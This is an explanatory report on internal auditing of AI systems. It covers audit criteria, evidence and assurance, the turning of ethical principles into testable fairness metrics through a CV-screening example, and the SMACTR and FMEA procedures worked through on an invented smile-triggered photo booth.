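# Internal Auditing Frameworks and Documentation Requirements for AI Systems

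## What an AI audit is and where the practice comes from

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor collects evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a conclusion. In an internal audit, the organisation that owns the system does the audit or pays someone else to do it, and the auditors did not build what they audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, date internal auditing to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Auditing AI is more recent. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, contrast it with auditing in finance, health care and software, where auditors already have settled tools, metrics and procedures.

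### The basic terms, on one case

Suppose a company uses software to score job applicants' CVs, and recruiters read only the CVs with high scores. The company has two written rules. The share of women who get through must stay within three percentage points of the share of men, and a recruiter must read a sample of the rejected CVs each week. An auditor from another department checks whether the company follows these rules.

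The two rules are the audit criteria. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), general guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines criteria as the requirements against which an auditor compares the evidence. They can come from a statute, a contract, an industry standard or the company's own policy, so the auditor could add employment law to the criteria.

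The weekly rereading is also a control. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets standards for the profession, defines a control in its *Glossary Comparison* (2024) as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its goals. The auditor has to find out whether recruiters actually do the rereading and whether it would catch a good applicant the tool had wrongly rejected.

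ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and can be verified. Here it might be the tool's logs, a test on several thousand old CVs and interviews with recruiters. A manager's remark that "we always reread them" would still need to be verified. If the logs show that recruiters skipped the rereading in five weeks out of twelve, that is a finding in both ISO's and the IIA's sense of the word. The IIA uses the term only for a gap between the criteria and the actual state of things, so a report with no findings is good news. ISO also counts a record that a rule was kept as a finding, so under its definition a report with no findings is unfinished.

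The auditor draws a conclusion from all the findings, and that conclusion gives assurance. The IIA describes assurance as a statement meant to raise other people's confidence in how an organisation governs itself and manages its risks, measured against established criteria. An auditor who went through twelve weeks of logs and reran the tests can give stronger assurance than one who read the policy and spoke to one manager.

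The purpose of an AI audit is accountability. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), an early and detailed proposal for internal AI audits, defines accountability as being answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts. A CV tool cannot be answerable, but the company can be if its governance makes clear who answers for what. An audit does not create that governance, but it gives a board or a regulator a record they can use to hold somebody to the rule about rereading.

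### Evaluations, impact assessments and quality assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. A company that runs ten thousand CVs through a CV-screening tool and measures the pass rates has carried out an evaluation. The paper uses "verification" to mean confirming one specific claim, such as a vendor's statement that it removed applicants' names from the training data. An audit can draw on both, and adds a qualified auditor, a standard to judge by and a conclusion that others can rely on. For example, if an evaluation finds a gap of four percentage points in pass rates, the auditor compares it with the rule that allows three.

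An impact assessment describes whom a system could affect and how badly. Raji and colleagues divide a social impact assessment into two steps: judging how severe the risks are in the particular setting, and identifying the social, economic and cultural harms that could follow. The assessment has no pass mark; in SMACTR, the audit framework they propose, auditors write it early and use it to decide what to examine. *Auditing of AI* (2024) uses the similar term "impact audit" differently, for an investigation of the effects of a system's output, including how common they are.

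Quality assurance is the practice most similar to AI auditing, and Raji and colleagues concede that the goals of the two overlap. They illustrate the difference with a power plant that produces electricity reliably but pollutes the river. By the same reasoning, a CV-screening tool could pass engineers' tests for reliability and accuracy and still turn women away, because it accurately predicts the decisions of managers who did so.

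*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for checks on the technology and "assurance" for checks on technology and process together, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after something has gone wrong. But an audit does not have to follow a failure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) separates retrospective audits, which examine past behaviour, from prospective ones, which an organisation can run before it releases a system or after it makes a major change.

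### Who does the checking

Auditors traditionally classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In ISO's usage, a first-party audit is an internal audit, which the organisation conducts itself or has someone conduct on its behalf. A party with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, conducts a second-party audit. For instance, the company in the example would be conducting a second-party audit if it had bought its CV tool and inspected the vendor. Independent bodies, such as certifiers and government regulators, conduct third-party audits.

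Writers on AI have borrowed these labels without agreeing on what they mean. The table compares ISO's usage with that of three papers: *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024).

| Who checks the CV tool | ISO | *Pragmatic auditing* | *Addressing the regulatory gap* | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
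| Another team in the same company | First party | Second party | First party | Internal |
| A firm that the company hires | First party if it runs the internal audit, third party if it certifies | Third party, if independent | Second party | External |
| A government regulator | Third party | Third party | Third party | Third party |

Audits by hired firms are the hardest to classify. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points out that some people would call a paid consultant's work a third-party audit, while others would deny that it is external oversight at all because the company pays for it. When a company announces a "third-party audit", who paid the auditor and what the auditor was allowed to see matter more than the label.

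There is firmer agreement on the minimum requirement for an audit. *AI auditing* (2024) counts a check inside a company as an audit only if the auditors are adequately separate from the builders or the audit process is distinct from the engineering process. Developers' tests of their own CV tool are useful, but they count as self-assessment.

### What insiders can see, and the conflict they carry

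An outsider can usually test the CV tool only by feeding it inputs and studying the outputs. A researcher could, for example, send in pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name and show that the tool treats men and women differently. But Raji and colleagues note that outsiders do not normally see the training data or the intermediate versions of a model, which companies often protect as trade secrets. An internal auditor can examine the data, read the messages in which somebody chose the cut-off score and ask the engineers why they dropped an earlier version. The auditor can also do this before launch, while the company can still abandon the product with little harm to applicants.

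The difference in access is not absolute. Brundage and colleagues report that developers of the most capable models sometimes give outside assessors non-public information, generally under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Gomez and colleagues write that internal audit is intended to have unrestricted access, but whether a given company's auditors have it in practice must be checked case by case.

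Insiders also have a conflict of interest, which the IIA defines as a situation, activity or relationship that may influence, or appear to influence, an auditor's objective judgement. An employee who reports on the employer's product appears to have a conflict however honest the report. Brundage and colleagues also describe real pressures: safety teams can come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early so that a release stays on schedule. They conclude that company statements are informed by access but lack credibility, and that outside assessors often have the opposite problem. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies from outside, so they too have a stake in the answer, but that does not affect whether their argument is sound.

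Verma and colleagues give two more reasons why outsiders put little trust in internal audits: organisations run them in very different ways and seldom disclose the results. Common standards and publication could fix both problems, but the conflict of interest would remain. The profession usually addresses that conflict by having internal auditors report directly to the board, which is one of several safeguards for independence.

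### What finance, aerospace and medical devices lent

The idea of auditing controls as well as accounts comes from finance. According to Raji and colleagues, when companies began to automate their bookkeeping in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer". In the 1970s, the Equity Funding Corporation scandal and the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build internal controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made sweeping changes to the profession and increased the focus on financial reporting and fraud detection. An auditor who looks only at an AI model's outputs is in roughly the same position as auditors in the 1950s. Finance also offers a warning against governance that relies on risk assessment alone, which critics have faulted for failing to anticipate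 the 2008 crisis.

Checklists and traceability come from aerospace. A checklist reminds designers of known questions and past failures at the right moment. It can also turn into box-ticking, so Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions and prefer that engineers describe how they assessed a risk. Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement from its source into the product's design and back. Commercial aviation's record of about one accident per two million flights makes these methods attractive, although the same industry had the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators all worked for many years to achieve that record, and nobody can say how much of it is due to checklists or audits.

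Medical device makers contributed the most direct model for AI documentation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set manufacturing rules for devices since 1978. A review of recalls from 1983 to 1989 traced about 44 percent of the underlying quality problems to device design, which better factory checks would not have fixed. Congress authorised design controls in 1990, and the agency added them to its rules in 1996, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). Design controls are documented procedures by which a manufacturer shows that the finished product suits its intended use and that it has anticipated the risks. The intended use determines how strict they are, so a deep brain implant needs far stricter controls than a tongue depressor. Raji and colleagues apply this point to AI, where the same algorithm might be used to identify cats or tumours.

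FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) explains that the rule did not prescribe particular design practices because devices vary so much. Manufacturers chose their own methods and had to keep proof that they followed them. The proof went into the design history file, a running record of design inputs and outputs, reviews, tests and changes. The FDA has since retired that name, and under the rule in force since February 2026, a "design and development file" holds the corresponding records.

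The same revision ended the exemption of internal audit reports from FDA inspection. Manufacturers had asked the agency to keep it, some because they worried that the reports would otherwise become less complete or less useful. FDA refused in its *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), reasoning that foreign regulators could already see such reports and that companies keep them in the ordinary course of business. AI companies face the same trade-off, since auditors have a reason to write less when they expect a regulator to read the report, but outsiders have no grounds for trusting a report that none of them may read.

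### The difficulty that AI adds

Traceability and design controls both depend on someone being able to follow a written requirement into the product. This is often possible in conventional software. An engineer given the requirement "reject applicants without a driving licence" writes a few lines of code that do so, and an auditor can read them. The judgements a machine-learning model has learned are not written as lines of code. Developers supply examples, such as past CVs and the hiring decisions, and the training process adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs fit the examples. If the model then marks down applicants with a career gap, the auditor cannot find that rule in the code because nobody wrote it.

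Raji and colleagues add that the requirements may never have been written down, and that some faults appear only after release. They also describe entanglement, in which a model mixes its data sources so that a change to one part can alter behaviour elsewhere. A developer who corrects the pass rate for women, for example, cannot assume that the tool still treats older applicants as before. Fast, iterative development is also harder to audit than the slower methods of the older industries, which produced documents at every step.

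Verma and colleagues separate auditability from explainability. In their account, an auditor can still assess a system that nobody can fully explain, provided there are documents, traceable data and logs to work from. The auditor relies on tests of how the model behaves and on the record of how people built it. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try, and the record describes what the developers intended, which may not be what the model learned. Where the record is missing, Raji and colleagues suggest that internal auditors help the engineers reconstruct it. This is sensible, but the IIA treats advice and assurance as separate services, and an auditor who helped write the file is badly placed to judge it afterwards.

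A complete audit therefore moves in order from criteria through procedure, documents, evidence and conclusion to consequence. For the CV tool, someone first sets a margin of three percentage points as the criterion for "fair hiring". The auditor then follows a set procedure, reads the documents that the developers kept, gathers evidence through tests and interviews, and reaches a conclusion, stating how strong it is. Finally, a person with the authority to change or withdraw the tool has to act on the conclusion or record why they did not.

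## Turning ethical principles into criteria an auditor can test

Principle-based AI ethics, the attempt to guide AI development by publishing high-level values, has produced many commitments such as "we are committed to fairness" but far fewer criteria that an auditor can test. An auditor can't test a commitment like this until someone decides what would break it. A testable criterion might require a CV-screening tool to pass women at a rate within three percentage points of the rate for men. Turning a principle into a criterion takes a series of choices, which can determine whether a system passes before anyone tests it.

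### How far published principles agree

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 documents in which companies, governments, universities and others set out principles for AI, and grouped the principles under eleven headings. No principle appears in all 84 documents. Transparency appears in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Dignity appears in only 13 and solidarity in 6.

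These numbers overstate the agreement because the headings are broad. "Justice and fairness" covers non-discrimination, accessibility, diversity and the right to challenge a decision. One company could promise equal pass rates and another an appeals form, and both would count as endorsing fairness. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to carry them out. Some proposed measures also conflict. For example, larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. A hiring company faces the same problem when it has to record applicants' sex to compare pass rates.

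Newer reviews cover more documents. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) identified 17 principles in 200 guidelines and recommendations, according to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), which also lists a review that found 22. The totals depend on how finely reviewers sort similar wording, so they are poor evidence that AI ethics has gained new values since 2019. For example, Verma and colleagues list human oversight among the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, but it has no heading of its own among the eleven principles.

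### Six steps from a value to a record

The table shows how a value becomes something an auditor can check, with the CV tool as the example. The right-hand column shows one sensible way to divide this work, though companies divide it differently.

| Step | The CV tool | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "We hire fairly" | The board |
| Definition | Men and women who apply get through at similar rates | Top management, after hearing lawyers and people whom the tool affects |
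| Requirement | The tool must not pass women at a clearly lower rate than men, or the reverse | The manager who owns the tool |
| Metric | The difference between the two pass rates, measured each quarter | Data scientists propose it and the owner approves it |
| Threshold | Three percentage points, with a minimum number of applicants | Top management |
| Required record | A dated file with the definition, the reasons for it, the test data, the results and the name of whoever approved them | The company's audit or compliance policy |

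Auditors do not set the value, definition or threshold, because they would then have to audit their own choices. They can still object that a step is missing or that the metric does not fit the definition.

The definition of fairness matters most, and a company can easily choose one without noticing. A data scientist who picks a fairness metric from a software library also picks a definition, even if management never discussed it.

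Metrics can also fail to measure what they are supposed to measure. *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022), a procedure for assessing AI systems, gives the example of software that estimates how dangerous a defendant is. The software should predict whether the person is likely to commit an offence serious enough to justify detention before trial, but developers may be tempted to use arrests or convictions for any offence because these are easier to find in the data. A CV tool has the same weakness if it defines "qualified" as "hired by a manager in the past".

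*capAI* recommends basing threshold values on industry benchmarks. A benchmark shows what competitors achieve, but not whether applicants should have to accept it. If every vendor's tool has a gap of ten points, matching the benchmark does not make a company fairer.

Some teams will find it easier to start by listing possible failures. Raji and colleagues propose that a company use its own AI principles as the audit standard and build the risk analysis around ways of failing to meet them. For the CV tool, engineers might list rejecting qualified women, misreading foreign diplomas and marking candidates down for career gaps, then write a requirement to prevent each one. They could begin without a complete theory of fairness, but they would miss any failure that nobody on the team had thought of.

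The criteria also depend on who writes them. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, studied 40,079 files in which software developers give written instructions to AI coding agents, and found ethics-related statements in 39.4 percent of them. In these statements, accountability mostly meant that a human must approve what the agent does. Fairness meant accessibility and localisation, which is hardly what a rejected job applicant would mean by it. The rules mainly concerned developers, maintainers and other people around the project, and rarely society at large. Gao and colleagues matched statements to principles by content, so some of these rules may be ordinary good engineering, and they did not test whether the agents obey them.

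### One principle, two verdicts

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the tool selects 40 of the men and 28 of the women. A panel of experts then reads all 200 CVs and judges 50 of the men and 35 of the women to be qualified, including everyone the tool selected.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selected | 40 | 28 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 28% |
| Qualified | 50 | 35 |
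| Share of the qualified whom the tool selected | 80% | 80% |

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rough screen for discrimination in hiring. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's bias-audit law relies on a similar ratio. Here the ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70, so the tool fails. It also fails the company's own rule, since the gap is twelve percentage points and the rule allows three.

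Equal opportunity, in the technical sense, requires the tool to identify the same share of qualified applicants in each group. The tool passes because it identifies 40 of 50 qualified men and 28 of 35 qualified women, which is 80 percent in both cases.

Both calculations are correct. Because the tool selects only qualified people, each group's selection rate is the share who are qualified multiplied by the share of qualified members it selects: 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 for men and 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28 for women. The 0.80 cancels out of the ratio, leaving 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. As long as the tool selects qualified men and women at the same rate and selects nobody else, the ratio stays at 0.70.

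To reach 0.80 while still selecting 40 men, the company would need to select 32 women. If it selected 32 of the 35 qualified women, it would be selecting 91 percent of qualified women but 80 percent of qualified men, and would fail equal opportunity. If it instead kept the 28 and added four women whom the panel judged unqualified, it would pass both tests but select people who may not be able to do the job. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) describes equality of opportunity and demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, as mutually exclusive. That is slightly too strong, because they conflict only when the groups differ in how many people qualify and the company refuses to select anyone who does not.

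The value judgement is whether the employer should have to account for the difference between 50 and 35. Someone who prefers equal opportunity takes that difference as given and thinks an employer owes equal treatment to people who are qualified today. Someone who prefers the four-fifths rule wants the employer to explain the difference, which might come from unequal schooling or an unnecessary job requirement. More data would not settle this disagreement. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, call the choice between incompatible definitions of fairness "fundamentally political".

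Part of the dispute is factual, though, because the panel may be wrong. If it overlooked ten qualified women whom the tool also rejected, the tool found only 28 of 45 qualified women, or 62 percent, and would fail equal opportunity as well. An auditor can test the four-fifths rule with only a count of who applied and who got through, but testing equal opportunity requires a trustworthy judgement on every applicant, including those the company rejected, which few employers have.

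A company that sees its results under two definitions before choosing one has a reason to prefer the one it passed. *capAI* therefore has companies set metrics and target values before development starts, since managers and data scientists under pressure to finish may otherwise rationalise whatever performance they got. Setting these in advance also protects the company from a critic who runs ten metrics and publishes the worst result. The auditor should check the date on the document and also search the logs for earlier runs, because someone may have run informal tests before writing it. If the company later changes its definition, it should record why and report the results under both definitions.

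The criterion should also state how many applicants the test needs. With 100 applicants in each group, a tool that favoured neither sex would still show a gap of twelve points or more by chance about seven times in 100.

### Principles that resist measurement

Dignity has no obvious metric. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines they reviewed leave it undefined, apart from one statement that it belongs to humans and not to robots. Some guidelines do connect it to practical matters, such as sparing people automated classification or unknowing contact with an AI system. An auditor can test the second. For example, a company might have to tell job applicants that software scores their CVs, offer a human reading to anyone who asks, and reply within two weeks. The auditor can read the notice, send test requests and check a sample of the replies.

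The auditor can draw only correspondingly narrow conclusions. "The company informed applicants and answered 46 of 50 requests on time" is a finding, but "the tool respects human dignity" goes well beyond the evidence. An audit of the process also cannot answer the objection that automated classification is itself an affront to dignity, because no notice or reply would satisfy someone who believes that.

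Human oversight is easier to test, since an auditor can observe whether people intervene. Suppose recruiters reread 300 rejected CVs in a quarter and reverse no decisions. The tool may be very good, or the recruiters may be accepting its decisions without checking them, so a log of 300 clicks on "reviewed" is weak evidence on its own. An auditor could plant 20 CVs from strong candidates among the rejected ones and count how many rejections the recruiters reverse. The auditor could also ask whether recruiters have the authority to overrule the tool and enough time to read properly.

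Verma and colleagues describe explainability as a key principle underlying the EU AI Act, but point out that the Act gives no specific technique for achieving it in an audit. The company therefore has to decide what an explanation must contain and who must be able to understand it.

Auditors can also check documentation instead of taking measurements. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) divides each of four principles (reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence) into three sub-principles, and divides those into requirements for model cards, the short documents that describe a model's intended use, test results and limits. The paper marks whether each requirement is present in existing guidelines and cards. These checks are quick and repeatable, but a card with a vague or incorrect section on risks would still be marked as including one.

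### Ethics-based auditing

Ethics-based auditing is a general method for organising these choices. Mökander and Floridi define it as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, a department or a technical system. The method covers what a company ought to do beyond its legal duties, so a tool could comply with employment law and still fail the audit.

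Mökander and colleagues distinguish three approaches and recommend combining them. Auditors can examine the reasons behind decisions (a functionality audit), the source code (a code audit) or the effects of the outputs (an impact audit). For the procedure, they take over eight steps from the Information Accountability Foundation, a policy organisation:

1. Describe the system's purpose.
2. Define the standards or verifiable criteria for judging it.
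3. Disclose the process, including how the system uses data and who takes part.
4. Assess the impact on individuals, communities and the environment.
5. Evaluate whether the benefits and the mitigated risks justify using the system.
6. Determine how far it is reliable, safe and transparent.
7. Document the results and the reasoning.
8. Review periodically.

Management is mainly responsible for making the system ethically sound. The auditor verifies management's claims and checks whether the documents are sufficient to answer questions from an authority or from anyone the system has assessed.

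The CV tool got its two verdicts at the second step, and the method leaves the choice of definition to the company. Mökander and colleagues design the procedure to work with any predefined set of principles that is coherent and justifiable. They argue that which definition of fairness a company uses matters less than stating it openly and justifying it in public. Publication puts some pressure on the company because it can no longer switch definitions quietly. It also makes it easier to spot what they call "ethics shopping", picking principles to suit what one already does. But a woman who thinks the company chose the wrong definition gets only an explanation. There is also a wider dispute over whether published principles can hold a company to account at all.

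The fifth step also requires judgement, because there is no common scale for comparing faster hiring with a qualified applicant's lost chance. Mökander and Floridi list 16 constraints on the method, including conflicts between values, tests that may not predict real-world behaviour, and audited companies that may behave adversarially. They suggest that an audit should aim for resolutions that are at least publicly defensible, even if imperfect.

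Under this method, auditors and system owners also develop procedures for each case together. This helps the auditors understand the local context, but it can leave them judging a metric they helped to choose. Mökander and colleagues propose revoking the licences of auditors and system owners when a system fails. That could deter outside firms from being lenient, but internal auditors usually don't hold such a licence.

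### capAI

The capAI procedure applies ethics-based auditing to the conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk AI system meets EU requirements. Floridi and colleagues wrote it in March 2022 for the proposed AI Act, more than two years before the final Act came into force, so it is not a guide to current law. It is still unusually detailed, and *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) calls it a notable exception in a literature that mostly treats these procedures as a secondary concern.

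A company using capAI produces three documents: an internal review protocol, a summary datasheet for the EU's public database and an optional scorecard for customers. The protocol has 40 items covering a system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. Each item has a supporting record and a person accountable for it. The top manager responsible for AI describes the company's values and names who must ensure that systems follow them. The project manager supplies an ethical assessment and documents the performance criteria. Later, a data scientist describes how the model performs on protected attributes such as sex, and the product owner describes the complaints process.

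This is much closer to an audit file than a page of principles is. If the CV tool turns out to disadvantage women, an investigator can find out who set the criteria and who reported the results. Several items also cover things that are hard to measure, by requiring a schedule for reviewing the system against the company's values or a contact point for complaints. But the required record is often only a short description, so a company could satisfy the item by listing a complaints address that nobody reads.

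The project manager answers 15 of the 40 items, including the performance criteria, while the top manager answers only seven. The hardest choice, between the four-fifths rule and equal opportunity, could therefore fall to a fairly junior person with a launch date to meet, who could complete the protocol for the CV tool under either definition. The company can prevent this by having top management approve the fairness definition and its threshold. All four people who answer the items also work on the system or are responsible for it, so a completed protocol is a self-assessment until somebody independent has checked it.

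The scorecard omits the choice of fairness metric. The sample in *capAI*, for a fictional company's recommendation system, lists the guiding values as fairness, transparency and inclusion, and links to a fuller description. If the scorecard for a CV-screening tool used the same words, a customer could not tell whether the tool had passed on equal selection rates or on equal opportunity. One more line with the metric, the threshold, the date the company set them and the result would show which.

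## How an internal audit runs, from scoping to final report

Once a company has criteria, its auditors need a procedure for applying them. Raji and colleagues proposed one in 2020, called SMACTR, and a lot of later work on AI auditing builds on it. The name stands for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The artifacts are mostly documents. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), an outside study of a social network's software, still cites SMACTR as a framework for companies that audit their own systems.

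A team of employees carries out the audit while the product is in development, and leads engineers and managers through it. Raji and colleagues say the work has to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". They want a fixed procedure partly because people accept a result more readily when they trust the process behind it. They cite surveys in which a settled audit method made companies more willing to pay their taxes. The comparison is imperfect because internal auditors, unlike tax offices, usually cannot fine those who ignore them.

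Raji and colleagues explain the stages with two invented projects at Company X, a consulting firm whose five AI principles are transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Another wants software that screens for child abuse.

| Stage | Inputs | Auditors write | Others write | Decision it informs |
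|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The client's request and the company's principles | Ethical review, social impact assessment | Product team: requirements document, statement of principles | What the audit should examine |
| Mapping | Scoping documents, existing records, interviews | Stakeholder map, interview records | Both teams: first failure analysis | Which risks to test first |
| Artifact collection | Records from development | Checklist of required documents | Product team: model card, datasheet | Whether testing can begin |
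| Testing | The system, its documents and the ranked risks | Test results, ethical risk chart | | How serious each risk is |
| Reflection | Test results and the principles from scoping | Summary report | Both teams: remediation plan | Whether to release, change or abandon the product |

### Scoping

The product team gives the auditors a requirements document describing what the client wants, and confirms in writing which principles apply. The auditors look for similar products inside the company and among competitors, and consider who the system could harm. They barely work with the system itself at this point.

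They then write the ethical review, supported by the social impact assessment. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because developers build in assumptions they do not notice. They also suggest asking reviewers for a first judgement, then whether they might later regret it. An internal ethics board reads the proposal and records its views.

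Raji and colleagues allow a lighter version of the process. Whether the photo booth is a good candidate depends on who is affected by its errors as well as how serious they are. A missed smile seems minor, since the customer is annoyed or goes home without a picture, but a lighter audit would be harder to justify if this happened more often to some groups of customers than to others.

### Mapping

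In the mapping stage, the auditors make a stakeholder map that lists who worked on the system and what each person contributed, so that a later investigator knows whom to ask. They also draw an overview of the system, which matters most when several models feed into one product, and read any records of earlier versions.

Auditors also interview the engineers, because decisions that make sense separately can cause problems together. Suppose an engineer trains the smile-triggered photo booth on celebrity photographs because the smiles in them are already labelled, and a designer removes the shutter button because the camera is automatic. A customer whose smile the model fails to recognise then has no way to take a picture. The engineer and designer might not notice this problem, and a good average score on test photographs would not reveal it. Raji and colleagues therefore ask auditors to write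 down what the project's metrics leave out.

Mapping shows that the booth would exclude some autistic people, people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and anyone who wants a serious portrait. More accurate smile detection would not help customers who do not intend to smile.

### Ranking failures with FMEA

The auditors and engineers also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a structured search for ways a product could fail. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) traces the method to a 1949 US military procedure and says Ford brought it into car making in the 1970s. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it to examine ethical risks in large-scale AI products.

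In the usual version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists each failure with its effect, its cause and the controls that might catch it. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe the effect is, how often the failure occurs and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

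The scores below are illustrative and do not come from Raji and colleagues.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The booth misses a smile | 4 | 6 | 7 | 168 |
| The booth misses a smile, after fixes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| The booth sends customers' photographs to strangers | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |

A missed smile initially scores 4 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 7 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 168. It is hard to detect because the booth keeps no record of pictures it did not take. The engineers then retrain the model on more varied faces, which lowers occurrence to 3. They also put back the shutter button and log each use, so the company can see where the automatic trigger failed. This lowers difficulty of detection to 3. Severity stays at 4 because a missed smile is as annoying as before. The new product is 4 × 3 × 3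 = 36.

Sending photographs to strangers also scores 36 (9 × 2 × 2). A team that ranked risks by the product alone would treat an occasional missed smile and a serious breach of privacy as equally urgent. In a starker manufacturing example from Quality Digest (2020), a defect that can kill the customer (10 × 8 × 3) and one that causes minor annoyance (3 × 8 × 10) both score 240.

Multiplying the scores is a problem because, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, the scales are ordinal, which means they put things in order without showing how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores also yield only 120 different products, with 21 combinations producing 36.

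Small changes in a score also have uneven effects. Raising the severity of the original missed smile from 4 to 5 adds 42 to its product, while raising the severity of the privacy breach from 9 to 10 adds only 4. A one-point disagreement over severity could therefore move the less serious failure much further up the list than the more serious one.

Teams must also make sure that failures get higher detection scores when they are harder to detect. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which applies the method to machine learning, describes a scale from least to most likely to be detected. Taken literally, that scale would give a failure a higher risk number if it were easier to detect. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) avoids this problem by scoring "lack of detectability". It also ties the ends of its scales to frequencies.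 The lowest occurrence score means a failure in fewer than 0.01 percent of cases, and the highest means a failure in more than 5 percent. Two teams are more likely to agree on such a score than on "rare" or "frequent", although the paper notes that scoring remains subjective where data are missing.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that the list of failures needs checking as much as the scores do. Shebl and colleagues had two teams in one English hospital trust analyse how staff used two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. The teams described the main steps of the process correctly, but nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses. The teams also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year.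 Staff do not report every incident, so the teams may have been closer to the truth about frequency, but they should still have listed missed doses, the most commonly reported problem.

Car makers have moved away from ranking failures by the product of their severity, occurrence and detection scores, known as the risk priority number. In 2019 the American and German industry bodies published a joint handbook, which the American body called the first international guide to the method (AIAG, 2019). According to the German guide *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (VDA QMC, 2023), an "action priority" replaces the risk priority number. The new ranking gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection (Quality Digest), so the privacy breach would get attention before the missed smile. An AI auditor can put severe failures first without the handbook by reviewing every failure with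 a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product, which was already the practice under the older method.

### Artifact collection, and a figure to check

Before testing, the auditors draw up a checklist of the documents that development should have produced and check which ones exist. The product team supplies the model card and the datasheet. Records are often scattered across teams or missing, and the auditors may be able to make the team write the missing ones retrospectively. A gap is also informative, because a team that cannot produce a record of its tests may not have run them.

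The booth's model card includes a warning against treating a smile as proof of happiness. A shopping centre would make this mistake if it used the booth to measure its visitors' happiness.

The datasheet describes CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 face images labelled with attributes such as "smiling". Raji and colleagues report that 58.1 percent of the faces are female and 77.8 percent belong to people aged 45 or under. Their source for skin tone, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), reports that 85.8 percent are lighter-skinned and 14.2 percent darker-skinned, but Raji and colleagues reverse the two figures.

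An engineer who relied on the reversed figures would conclude that the booth needed more pictures of lighter-skinned people, and adding them would make the imbalance worse. An auditor who only confirmed that the datasheet had an entry on skin tone would miss the error. Finding it requires checking the source, which takes a few minutes and is worth doing because the figures determine what data the company collects next. Even the corrected figures are rough. Merler and colleagues warn that the datasets they compare define "darker" and "lighter" differently.

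### Testing and the ethical risk chart

The auditors now test the system, starting with the risks that the failure analysis ranked highest. Raji and colleagues recommend adversarial testing, in which testers choose inputs that are likely to make the system fail. For the booth, these might be pairs of pictures that show the same smile but differ in lighting or the person's age. Auditors can also use the better-known kind of adversarial attack, in which someone alters pixels too subtly for a human to notice.

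In the invented case, the booth performs worse for some under-represented groups, which puts the justice principle at risk. It processes face images, which are biometric data, so privacy is also at risk.

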